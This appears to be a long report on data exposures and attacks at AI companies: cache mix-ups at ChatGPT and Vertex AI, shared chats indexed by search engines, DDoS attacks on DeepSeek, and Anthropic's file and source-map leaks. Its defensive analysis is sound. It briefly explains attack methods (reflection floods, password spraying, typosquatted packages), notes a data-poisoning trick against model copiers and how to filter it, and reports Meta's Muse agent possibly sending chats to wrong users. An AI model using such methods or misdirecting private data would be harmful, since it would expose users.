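Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a very similar failure. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI, its service for businesses that build on AI models, had sent some answers to the wrong recipients. Some of Google's proxies, the servers that pass requests along, had mishandled an uncommon technical instruction in a request. Answers on that connection then no longer matched their requests, so the next request received the answer meant for the previous one.

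The fault affected customers who received answers piece by piece as the model wrote them, and only on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude and open models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. It did not affect Google's own Gemini models. Google fixed the service for Claude by 26 September and for the last group of models two days later. Google said the number of misdirected answers was limited but gave no figure, and it did not link the fault to growth. Each misdirected answer could have revealed more than a chat title, because replies often repeat much of what the customer asked.

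More recently, Meta's AI agent Muse sent users chats that seemed to be meant for other people, according to internal company posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Shared connections could have caused this, but so could the agent choosing the wrong recipient.

### Preventing mix-ups and what it costs

The easiest protection is to store the owner's account number in every cached item and compare it with the account number of the person requesting the data. In the example, the server would have found Ines's number on data requested for Tom, discarded that data and fetched his from the main database. OpenAI added checks of this kind after the failure. They take a tiny fraction of a millisecond and a few bytes of memory per item. Adding them takes more effort, because engineers have to find every program that reads the cache, including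 the one that writes confirmation emails. The server must check the data it is about to return as well as the request, because Tom was allowed to make his request and checking his permission would not have revealed the error.

Closing the connection after a cancelled request prevents the next user from receiving someone else's answer, because that user gets a new connection with no leftover data on it. An ownership check catches a wrong answer only after it arrives. If opening a connection takes about as long as Zhang measured for OpenAI's main database, it adds about 45 milliseconds, which a user would not notice. Closing connections causes more trouble when servers cancel thousands of requests at once, because they all then reconnect to a cache that is already overloaded.

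The library's maintainers took several attempts to reach this solution. Their first repair made a cancelled request wait until its answer had arrived. NVD's *CVE-2023-28858*, an entry in the US government's register of software flaws, records that this protected only commands sent in batches. A second repair covered the other commands. A contributor then objected that the waiting could freeze a program permanently, and version 4.5.5 closed the connection instead, according to selfboot.cn. A company that installed only the first repair would still have been at risk. OpenAI's own account could have misled such a company because it placed the bug only in the part of the library that handles Redis clusters, while drago-balto's demonstration had used the ordinary part.

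Tests find such faults only if they recreate the conditions that cause them. On 15 March, apparently in 2023, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new Redis cluster to gain capacity, and the service failed because someone had set the connection limit wrongly. OpenAI had tested the cluster on a private copy of the service and in a limited release, but neither carried enough traffic to reach the limit. Testing at real load means paying for a second set of servers and for programs that simulate millions of users. The test should also give each simulated user distinct data and count the answers that reach the wrong user, because error messages alone would not reveal this most serious fault.

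Faults that depend on timing can be tested more easily by adding a delay. In drago-balto's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, a small program between the library and Redis delays all traffic by a tenth of a second, which leaves ample time to cancel a request at the wrong moment. The fault then appears reliably on an ordinary computer. The maintainers' first test waited a full second before cancelling, by which time the answer had arrived, so the test passed although the fault was still there.

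A company can also release each change to a small share of users first. This limits the number of people a fault can harm, but a short trial will probably miss a rare fault. On a service with 100 million requests a day, 1% of users make about a million requests a day, so an hour's trial would have only a 4% chance of producing the one-in-a-million fault. A trial of several days would be much more likely to produce it, but during a surge the change may add capacity that the service needs that evening. The company should then at least have the ownership checks in place before the release, and a quick way to undo the change.

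### When to take the service offline

ChatGPT had two outages on 20 March. Times below are Pacific and assume that OpenAI's status page used UTC, which fits the rest of the company's account. OpenAI (2023) began investigating the first outage at 2:18 a.m., 78 minutes after the server change, and declared it resolved at 3:17 a.m. Subscribers' payment details remained at risk until 10 a.m. The company did not connect the first outage with the mix-up, but a rise in cancelled requests would have produced many errors, and a repair could have restored the site without fixing the cause of those errors.

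Engineers should usually keep a service running while they fix errors, but one confirmed case of a user seeing another's data is a reason to stop it, because every further minute may expose more people and the company cannot undo the exposure. If engineers know which feature is at fault, they can turn off just that feature. A large service can seldom turn off its cache. In October 2023, the Redis cache that OpenAI used for logins largely stopped responding, and at the peak 70% of requests to GPT-4 through the API failed, according to OpenAI. A company should find out before a surge how much of its service can run without the cache.

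OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for several hours. It posted its first notice of the second outage at 9:41 a.m. and began releasing a fix at 1:12 p.m., to as many users at a time as its capacity allowed, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023). By 2:14 p.m. people could chat again, but without the history list, where the titles of other users' conversations had appeared. OpenAI later restored the list, except for a few hours of conversations.

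## Designing sharing features that do not publish private chats

A chatbot can expose private chats even when its software works as designed. In 2025, strangers could read conversations from ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Meta's AI app. In all three cases, users had pressed a share button, many apparently without understanding what it did.

### How a share link works

When a user shares a chat, the service usually copies the conversation to a new web page and gives the user its address. The page requires no login, so its only protection is a long random string in the address. A common format has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. If a service had created a billion such links, someone trying a million addresses a second would need more than 100 trillion years, on average, to find one.

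The danger is that a shared link will spread, not that someone will guess it. People paste these links into messages and forum posts, and anyone who receives one can pass it on. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with a link from a personal account can open it. Users cannot set an expiry date or restrict the link to named people. Links from a business or university workspace open only for members of that workspace, so OpenAI already has a stronger control but does not offer it to personal accounts.

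### How a shared page gets into search results

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that open a page, read it and follow its links. The search engine stores what they find in an index, which it uses to answer searches. A crawler can find a shared chat's address in a forum post or in a sitemap, a list of addresses that a website gives to search engines. The company running the chatbot can limit this in several ways.

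| Control | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Random address | Strangers finding the page by guessing | Anyone with the link can read the page and forward the link |
| Robots file (robots.txt), which lists pages that crawlers should not open | Obedient crawlers reading the page | A search engine can list the address if another site links to it |
| No-indexing instruction (noindex), on the page or in the header sent with it | Search engines that read and obey it listing the page | Anyone with the link can read the page, and archives can save it |
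| Login requirement | Crawlers and strangers opening the page | Permitted readers can copy the text |

Blocking a shared chat page in the robots file can stop a noindex instruction from keeping the page out of search results. Google's *Block Search Indexing with noindex* explains that the instruction works only if the robots file does not block the page, because a crawler has to open the page to read the instruction. Google may still list the address of a blocked page without having read the chat, which exposes the chat because a stranger needs only the address to open it.

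This probably happened to Claude. Over the weekend of 25 July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude chats in Google. Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). On 27 July, Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) checked the share pages and found a noindex header, but a robots block stopped crawlers from reading it. It could not establish whether the header had been there before the weekend. The block was probably older, because when Claude chats appeared in search results in 2025, Anthropic said that it blocked crawlers, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*.

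Claude's artifacts, the documents and small apps that users make with it, had a different kind of address, which the robots file did not include. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that on Monday afternoon artifacts still appeared in Google, but chats no longer did. Claude had gained many users that spring, but this surge does not explain the problem, because the 2025 case came before it.

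Google had made a simpler mistake in September 2023, when share pages for its chatbot, Bard, lacked a working noindex instruction (Willison, 2023). AI companies therefore had a public example of the risk well before the 2025 cases.

### ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI in 2025

OpenAI added a box to ChatGPT's sharing window that users could tick to let search engines list a chat. Archived help pages in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* show that OpenAI told users on 26 April 2025 that search engines did not index shared links, and on 28 April that they could turn indexing on. Three months later, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported nearly 4,500 chats in Google's results, including accounts of addiction and physical abuse. OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July, the day after that report, and called it a "short-lived experiment".

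The true number was much higher than 4,500, which Fast Company had described as probably incomplete. A researcher had collected nearly 100,000 indexed chats, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Not all of them were necessarily made public by accident. The collection included confidential contracts and discussions of relationship problems, but also many requests for LinkedIn posts from users who may not have minded.

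ChatGPT was growing at the time, from 500 million weekly users in March to nearly 700 million in early August, according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025). A 40% rise in that time is fast, but OpenAI could plan for it, and it added the box deliberately. Because the service was so large, even a small rate of misunderstanding affected many people, but the dates do not suggest that a surge caused the problem.

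Grok's case became public on 20 August 2025, when Forbes's *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 of its chats. That figure was Google's estimate of its search results, and a search the next day gave nearly 300,000, according to the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*, so both numbers are approximate. The pages included medical questions, at least one password, and spreadsheets and other files that users had uploaded. xAI did not respond to Forbes.

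A surge does not explain the Grok exposure either. Martin could not establish when xAI added the share button, but X users had been warning since January that Google was indexing Grok chats. xAI had also been reminded of the risk recently, when OpenAI withdrew its option. Grok's account on X claimed at the time that Grok had no such feature, and Musk replied "Grok ftw" (for the win).

Meta's app had its own public feed, called Discover, where users could post their chats, so the chats could find readers without search engines. Meta released the app in late April 2025, and on 12 June several outlets reported that people were posting private matters there. The posts included home addresses and details of court cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). The reports gave examples but no total. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public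 feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that some users seemed to think the share button saved a chat privately. Of the three cases, only Meta's came within weeks of a product launch, but the feed was part of the design, so the timing does not suggest that engineers made a mistake under pressure.

### What users clicked and what they saw

| | ChatGPT | Grok | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
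| Steps to publish | Share, then tick a box | Share | Share, then "Post to feed" |
| What the screen said | "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text about web searches | No warning | By August, that anyone could see a post on the public feed |
| Default | Chat private; shared link kept out of search | Chat private; shared link open to search | Chat private until posted |
| Undoing it | User could delete the link, but search results could remain for a while | Martin describes no way to withdraw a page | Mozilla asked Meta to explain how to delete posts permanently |

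The default for shared links seems to have mattered a great deal. Grok made every shared chat available to search engines, whereas ChatGPT did so only if the user opted in. Google listed several times as many Grok chats as the researcher had collected from ChatGPT, even though Grok had far fewer users. The two counts used different methods, so the exact ratio means little.

Meta's wording is harder to judge because it changed. Digital Watch's *Meta AI adds pop-up warning after users share sensitive info* reports that users had always had to confirm a post, but that earlier screens had not explained the feature clearly. After the June reports, Meta added a warning that posts were "public and visible to everyone". The warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*. If so, someone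 who dismissed it while sharing a recipe would not have seen it again before sharing a medical question.

### Whether users had consented

The companies replied that users had chosen to share. OpenAI at first defended its label as "sufficiently clear", and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed out that everyone affected had picked a chat and then ticked a box. DIGIT reported that Meta said chats stayed private unless someone shared them. In 2026 Anthropic said Claude's links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves".

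This defence is strongest for ChatGPT, where publication took two deliberate actions. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, explained why people could tick the box and still be surprised. To understand the option, they had to know that a page can be open to anyone with its address yet absent from search engines, and that ChatGPT could control whether search engines listed it. Many people also click through any window that stands between them and their goal. Since hardly anyone sending a chat to a friend wants it to appear in Google, a sensible reader might assume that the box meant something else.

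xAI cannot use the same defence, because Grok's users agreed only to create a link. Even an AI researcher, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, was surprised to learn from Forbes that Google had indexed a summary he had made for his team. If a specialist misjudges the result of pressing a button, lack of care by users is a poor explanation.

Anthropic's argument does not account for what recipients do with a link. A user may send a chat to one colleague, who then posts the link on a forum without the user having chosen that. Claude's sharing screen said that "anyone with the link" could view the chat, but it gave no clear warning about search engines, according to TechSpot. TechCrunch also found files among the Claude material containing the names and phone numbers of primary school children, who had not chosen to share anything.

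OpenAI's decision took a convenient option away from users who want to publish their chats. They can still post a link or copy the text to their own website, which is a small inconvenience compared with having a stranger read a private chat about an illness.

### Why companies want people to share

Shared chats are free advertising for a growing product. Each link brings a reader to the company's website, and a reader who continues a shared ChatGPT conversation gets a copy in their own account. Shared chats that appear in search results can also reach people who have never tried the product. OpenAI said it wanted to help people "discover useful conversations", and Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* described the aim as spreading knowledge that users had chosen to make public.

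A new user facing an empty text box may also not know what to ask. Meta described Discover as a place to "share and explore how others are using AI", according to The Week (2025), and Willison suggested that the feed was on the app's opening screen for this reason. A company could get much of the same benefit from examples written by its staff or by users who had agreed to publication. Those examples cost money and need checking, whereas a feed fills automatically, so a feed is especially tempting to a company competing for new users.

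Public pages also attract marketers. Martin found some discussing how to create Grok chats that mentioned their businesses, hoping to rank higher in Google's results.

### Removing a page does not remove its copies

After withdrawing its option, OpenAI had nearly 50,000 chats removed from Google's index, according to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025). But the same investigation found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. A later count, in 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*, found shared chats from several companies in the archive.

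Google's removal tool affects only Google, as Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025) pointed out. Other search engines may keep listing the page, and the researcher who collected the ChatGPT chats has a copy that neither company can delete. The original page may also stay accessible after it is removed from search. After the Claude chats disappeared from Google in July 2026, Nolan found that many of the links still worked.

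A company should close the exposed pages first and then ask search engines and archives to remove their copies. It also has to tell the users, who may need to change a password or warn someone they wrote about. Closing every shared page will break some links that people shared on purpose, but they can create new ones.

### Checks before release

A reviewer can test a sharing feature with an invented chat and an ordinary account. *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why a robots.txt Disallow Is Not a Noindex* (Fernandez, 2026) recommends several of the search checks below.

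1. Open the link in a browser that is not logged in. Look for the author's name, uploaded files and any messages added after sharing. If the feature is meant for colleagues only, the page should not open at all.
2. Create several links and compare their addresses. A counter or a date in place of a random string would let strangers find other chats.
3. Request the page's headers and look for noindex, first as an ordinary visitor and then as Google's crawler, since a server can answer them differently. Lighthouse, Google's free page-testing tool, also reports the instruction, according to Chrome for Developers' *Page is blocked from indexing*.
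4. Read the robots file and make sure that it does not block pages that rely on noindex. Check chats, artifacts and uploaded files separately.
5. During a limited release, post a test link on a public page. Some weeks later, search Google for addresses from that part of the site, and use Google's URL Inspection tool to see how it has treated the page.
6. Delete the link, then try the old address again, as well as the direct address of any uploaded file.
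7. Ask people who did not work on the feature to send a chat to one friend. Then ask them who else could read it.

The last test can reveal a bad design, but a design that passes may still mislead many users. If all 20 people in a trial answer correctly, the true share of users who misunderstand could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million people sharing chats, that would be 140,000. A company should therefore choose a default that does no harm when users misread the screen, such as a link that opens only for people the user has named.

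## Keeping the service running under attack

Attackers targeted DeepSeek in January 2025, just as its chatbot was gaining millions of users, and the company responded by restricting who could open an account.

### How the attacks work

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a service more traffic than it can handle, so ordinary users cannot get through. The machines' owners usually don't know their devices are being used. Criminals infect home routers, cameras and video recorders, often by trying the manufacturer's default passwords, and control them together as a botnet.

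*Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes three types of attack, which attackers can combine. Volume attacks fill the network connection. Protocol attacks abuse the rules computers use to communicate, for instance by opening thousands of connections and never completing them. Application attacks send requests that look ordinary but take computing power to answer.

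Attackers often use reflection to generate large floods of traffic. They send short requests to someone else's server, such as one that tells computers the time, and forge the return address so that much longer answers go to the victim. A chatbot company does not need unrequested answers from time servers, so its network provider can discard them without turning away any users.

Application attacks are harder to filter, and AI companies are vulnerable to them. They strain a victim's computing power more than its network, according to *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025), and chatbots need a lot of computing power to answer. If a company's servers can write a million words a second, they can give 5,000 people a 200-word answer every second. An attacker who asks for 4,000 words each time can use all of that capacity with 250 requests a second. An alarm that only counts requests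 would not go off. *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025), by the Chinese security firm Antiy, warns of such attacks, which don't need a large botnet.

Automated password guessing also produces many requests, but it aims to get into accounts. A program may try many passwords on one account, or one common password on many accounts. If one user in 1,000 has chosen "12345678", a single guess at each of a million accounts opens about 1,000 of them, and no account has more than one failed login. A company therefore has to watch failed logins across all accounts as well as on each one. Locking an account after a few failures stops the first method, but it also lets an attacker lock out the owner. Increasing the delay after each failed attempt does less harm.

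### The attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek began investigating poor performance at 21:33 China time on 27 January (DeepSeek, 2025). At 00:19 on 28 January (still 27 January in Europe and America), it posted its notice of "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited registrations, though existing users could still log in. At first, only people with Chinese phone numbers could open an account, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek experiences outages and 'large-scale malicious attacks' amid overwhelming popularity*. DeepSeek later said only that registration "may be busy". The disruption lasted several days, and DeepSeek never specified what the attacks were.

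The technical accounts come from Chinese security firms. NSFOCUS, which sells protection against such attacks, published its observations in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). XLab, a laboratory of the firm Qianxin, gave its findings to the state newspaper Global Times, which reported them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and, a day later, in *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

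| China time | What the firm observed | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 or 4 January | First suspected attacks | XLab |
| 20 January, 23:21 | Reflection flood on the chat service, on the day DeepSeek released R1 | NSFOCUS |
| 25 January, 11:18 | Second flood on the chat service | NSFOCUS |
| 25 January, 15:33 | First wave against the API | NSFOCUS |
| 26 January, 13:12 | Second wave against the API | NSFOCUS |
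| 27 January, 18:09 | Third wave against the API | NSFOCUS |
| 28 January, 03:00 to 04:00 | Peak of application attacks; password guessing begins | XLab |
| 28 January, 13:12 and 15:01 | New floods after DeepSeek changes its servers' address | NSFOCUS |
| 30 January, 01:00 and 02:00 | Two botnets, RapperBot and HailBot, join in | XLab |

The first reported attacks came more than two weeks before R1 and most of the publicity, but the evidence for them is thin. XLab saw many requests reaching DeepSeek through proxies, intermediate computers that hide where a request comes from, and called these "suspected" attacks. Some ordinary users and data-collecting programs also use proxies. The newspaper's second article instead described the earliest attacks as reflection floods. The evidence is stronger for the escalation in late January, which closely followed DeepSeek's rise to fame.

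It is less clear that the attacks caused the outage. The three waves that NSFOCUS reported against the API lasted 35 minutes on average, so the third had probably ended more than two hours before DeepSeek began its investigation. XLab's account fits better, because in it the attackers switched on 27 January to web requests that imitated normal users. A third Chinese firm, 360, dated that switch to around midday, according to Guo and Ma's interviews with security experts, *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*.

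But real demand was rising steeply at the same time. In TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*, researchers at the security firm Trend Micro said that either popularity or an attack could explain the trouble. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security firm ImmuniWeb, suggested in SC Media UK that DeepSeek might have presented an ordinary overload as an attack. The attacks very probably took place, since three firms reported seeing them. How much of the outage they caused is unknown, and only DeepSeek has the records that could settle it.

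### Who ordered the attacks

Several of the Chinese accounts suggest that foreigners attacked DeepSeek for political reasons. XLab said that all the addresses used for password guessing were in the United States, and NSFOCUS put 20% of the attack infrastructure there, 17% in Britain and 9% in Australia. But the location of a machine is poor evidence of who controlled it. Half of the password-guessing addresses were exits of VPNs, which let users appear to be in another country. In a reflection attack, the traffic comes from servers that the attacker tricked into sending it. Botnets also use other people's devices, and by October 2025 the largest one drew most of its power from devices on US networks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site.

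About half a day after DeepSeek changed its servers' address, NSFOCUS recorded the first floods at the new one. It took the attackers' response as another sign of a professional team, but beginners could have done the same in that time, because the new address had to be public for users' browsers to look it up.

Both botnets were for hire, so knowing the operators' nationality would not identify the customer. Antiy's head, Xiao Xinguang, saw traces of American culture in RapperBot, whose early versions contained a link to a rap video. He turned out to be right about the operator. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. A year later he agreed to plead guilty, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported. But his customers chose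 many of the targets. The most frequent customers were extorting online businesses, including gambling sites in China, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), and China had more victims than any other country.

The prosecutors did not name DeepSeek in their announcement. Foltz wiped the botnet's logs about once a week, and the surviving attack data begin in April 2025, so they cannot show who paid for the January attack. Payment records or chat messages might still show this. HailBot's operators are harder to identify. Their program displays the words "hail china mainland", which Antiy interpreted as an attempt to frame China, but the words could just as easily be a joke.

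### Telling a crowd from an attack

A rush of real users and an attack both sharply increase requests, slow down pages and cause servers to fail. Attackers imitate crowds, as *Filtering DDoS Attacks from Unlabeled Network Traffic Data Using Online Deep Learning* (2020) describes, because a company that cannot tell attack traffic from real users has to serve both or block both.

Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, compared server records from surges of visitors to a television quiz site and a Chilean election site with records of password guessing and a computer worm. They grouped visitors by network. At the two busy sites, 43% and 83% of the networks active during the surge had also sent visitors earlier that day, compared with at most 14% at sites the worm reached. Real visitors also each sent fewer requests as the servers slowed, because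 they were waiting for pages to load, while the attacking programs kept their usual pace. A sudden rise in traffic was a less reliable sign of an attack, since traffic to the election site climbed to about half its peak within 40 seconds.

These measurements are old and come from small sites. Checking whether traffic comes from familiar networks could also badly mislead a company like DeepSeek, because when an app known mainly in China reaches first place in the United States, most of its new users arrive from networks that have never connected to it before.

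Completed sign-ups are another useful measure. The invented figures below cover one minute on a chatbot's registration page. For simplicity, the attacking programs never finish signing up, and the figures for the crude attack exclude the few real users who would also be on the page.

| | Usual minute | Rush of users | Crude attack | Rush with a subtle attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
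| Requests per address | 6 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Total requests | 6,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Completed sign-ups | 400 | 7,000 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Sign-ups per 100 addresses | 40 | 35 | 0 | 17.5 |

The last three columns have the same total, so the total cannot distinguish them. Requests per address reveal the crude attack but not the subtle one. If 35% of real visitors finish signing up during a rush, 3,500 sign-ups suggest about 10,000 real addresses, so about half the traffic is hostile.

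That estimate fails if the sign-up process has broken. When confirmation emails arrive an hour late, hardly anyone finishes, and a crowd of real people looks like an attack. Engineers should therefore check where visitors stop. People waiting for an email have reached the last step, while a simple flooding program keeps requesting the first page. An attacker who completes registrations will defeat this check too, but will have to do more work for each fake account.

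### What each defence costs

Most of the defences that a company can switch on during an attack also turn away some real users.

| Defence | What it costs | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Closing or restricting registration | Growth, at the moment when most people want to join | All new users, or those from the wrong country |
| Limiting requests per address or account | Little, if the limits are ready beforehand | People who share an address; heavy users |
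| Filtering suspicious traffic | A specialist firm's fees, and often its access to users' messages | VPN users; people on small or unfamiliar networks |
| Asking for proof of being human | Time for every visitor | Some disabled users; customers' own programs |
| Serving paying customers first | Goodwill among free users | Anyone who cannot pay |

Closing registration does not stop a reflection flood, which fills the network connection whether or not the sign-up page is open. It does reduce the load from new users and stop attackers from creating accounts in bulk. Some people also create bulk accounts to copy a model's abilities. DeepSeek's restriction would have made sense whether the company faced an attack, a surge of new users or both, so it isn't evidence of which occurred. Accepting only Chinese phone numbers kept the service open to people in China but excluded nearly everyone abroad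 who had just heard of it.

In the example, a limit of 20 requests a minute from each address would cut the crude attack from 100,000 requests to 40,000, but it would not stop any of the subtle attack. If 30 students at a university share one address and send five requests each in a minute, only 20 of their 150 requests get through. Limits on each account are fairer, but they only work once people have logged in.

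A filter that blocks legitimate users can do more harm than the attack. *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* (2022) describes a system for protecting the servers at the top of the internet's address directory. The system chooses between filters partly by how much legitimate traffic each would block. A chatbot company can do something similar by running a proposed filter on the previous day's records and counting how many completed sign-ups it would have blocked.

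CISA recommends CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles used to tell people from programs. AI models can now solve many of them, so CAPTCHAs delay a determined attacker less than they used to. A business whose software calls the API cannot solve them at all. For such customers, the company can reserve some servers that free users' traffic cannot reach. This works only if the two groups share no other bottleneck, such as the login system.

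When a company cannot tell users from attackers, it can make everyone queue. Ordinary schemes for sharing a server fairly may leave some people waiting indefinitely. *A Practical System for Guaranteed Access in the Presence of DDoS Attacks* (Kung, Lee and colleagues, 2015) proves that its method gives every visitor who follows its rules a maximum wait, even during a flood. A queue slows everyone down, but unlike a country restriction, it doesn't exclude anyone. Most attacks last less than an hour, according to measurements cited in *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026), so a company should also set each restriction to expire at a fixed time unless someone renews it.

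### Emergency changes can open new holes

DeepSeek changed its servers' address in the early hours of 28 January and added another on 30 January, according to 360. Changing the address can help for a while, but it is risky to do at night while the service is failing. The new server may not have the old one's firewall rules. If the company routes traffic through a filtering firm but leaves the original address open, attackers can bypass the filter. Engineers may also turn off a login check to save computing power and forget to turn it back on.

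A filtering firm usually has to decrypt web requests to inspect them, which means it can read users' chats. A company that hires one in the middle of an attack has little time to ask who will have access to the chats or how long the firm keeps its records.

A flood of traffic can also distract staff from a break-in. Xiao and 360 both raised this possibility for DeepSeek, but Xiao said there was not enough information to judge. There is also no evidence that an emergency change exposed DeepSeek's database. ANY.RUN, a malware analysis firm, thought the exposure was probably unrelated to the attacks.

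CISA advises checking after an attack that firewalls and other controls have the right settings. During a surge, one attack can follow another for weeks, so waiting until they stop may be too late. It is safer to record each emergency change as it happens, with the name of the person who will reverse it, and to scan any new address from outside on the same day. A company can avoid much of the risk by choosing a filtering firm and rehearsing the switch to it before an attack.

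### Fake sites and software packages

Some criminals use the company's name to attack its new users rather than the company itself. They can collect passwords or offer an infected app through a fake DeepSeek site with just a similar address and a copied design. People who have just heard of a product don't know its real address, and those who find registration closed are likely to search for another way in.

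Impersonators also target programmers through software libraries. On 29 January 2025, someone uploaded two packages, deepseeek (with an extra "e") and deepseekai, to the Python Package Index, from which programmers download free code. According to Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*, the packages collected information about the user and the computer, as well as environment variables, settings that often contain API keys and database passwords.

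The index blocked both packages soon after Positive Technologies, a security firm, reported them. The first had been available for 29 minutes and the second for eight. The firm counted 36 downloads through pip (the standard installer) and bandersnatch (a program that copies the whole index), and another 186 through browsers and other tools.

There were probably fewer victims than the 222 downloads. The firm's breakdown by country attributes 18 of the 36 downloads through pip and bandersnatch to bandersnatch, which copies packages automatically. Some of the other downloads may have come from security scanners. The theft also began only when someone ran the package's command. Even so, one stolen password to a company's database could have led to a serious breach.

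An AI company can make impersonation harder by registering obvious misspellings of its name as web addresses and package names before a launch, and by listing its official sites, apps and packages on one page. It cannot register every variation, so someone has to search for new ones each day during a surge and report them. The account that uploaded the fake DeepSeek packages had existed since June 2023 without any other activity, so an account's age is little help in spotting an impostor.

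## Controlling releases, suppliers and contractors at a frontier developer

A company can also lose secrets by publishing the wrong file or through an outside supplier that handles its data, software or models. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published internal files twice, both times within five weeks of Claude reaching first place in the App Store. In April a small group of outsiders reportedly used its most restricted model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning it trains models at or near the highest level of capability, so rivals and foreign governments have good reason to study anything it leaks.

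### Unpublished files on Anthropic's website

Anthropic ran its website on a content management system (CMS), which staff use to write pages and upload images and documents. Every uploaded file was public unless someone marked it as private. Visitors saw only published pages, but the system behind them answered requests from anyone, without a login. A person who knew how to query the system could get information about its files and then open drafts that no page linked to.

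Nolan (2026) reported the exposure on Thursday 26 March in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Fortune had asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material, and he found nearly 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Fortune told Anthropic that day, and the company closed off access.

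Most of the files seem to have been unused banners and logos. Others described an upcoming model that Anthropic considered the most capable it had trained, and a private event in the UK for the heads of large European companies. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic said the files were early drafts that involved no customer data, AI systems or core infrastructure. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" of an external tool and said its own AI tools had played no part.

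No customer losses have been reported, but Anthropic could no longer decide when the public would learn about a model that, according to the company's own draft, posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

Human error is a fair but incomplete description, because the CMS made files public by default and staff had to remember to change the setting for each one. If they forget once in 100 uploads, about 30 of 3,000 confidential files will be open to anyone. With a private default, the same lapse would break a page instead of exposing a confidential file. This would add little work, because the CMS can make a page's images public automatically when the page goes live. Closing database tables by default would make Lovable's apps safer in the same way.

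Long random addresses keep people from guessing the links to shared chats, but they don't protect files that the system lists publicly. Nolan pointed out that AI coding tools can now collect public files and find patterns in their names, so a company can't count on outsiders lacking the time to search.

### The source map in Claude Code

Five days later Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and edit software on a programmer's own computer. Anthropic distributed it through npm, a public registry where programmers download code packages. The package included a source map, a file that links released code back to the original.

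Programmers write code in many files, with readable names and comments. Before a release, a build program typically joins these files, removes the comments and shortens the names. The resulting code runs just as well but is hard to read. When it crashes, the error message may point to character 48,210 of a single enormous line, which is of little use to an engineer. A source map converts that position into a line of the original code. Many source maps also contain the full text of the original files so that the engineer's tools can display it. Anyone who has such a map can read the original code, so it should stay on the company's own systems.

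The security researcher Chaofan Shou was the first to point out the map file publicly, in a post on X that drew more than 28 million views, The Hacker News reported. The file gave access to more than 512,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) gave similar figures. Anthropic withdrew the version from npm, but one public copy on GitHub was soon forked, or copied to other accounts, 82,000 times.

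The code was for the "harness", the software that instructs the model, gives it tools and limits their use. Readers found plans for an agent that works in the background without waiting for its user. They also found instructions for contributing to public software projects without revealing internal Anthropic information, and a measure against competitors who train their own models on Claude's output. The measure adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to spoil the copied data. A competitor who knows this can try to filter those descriptions out.

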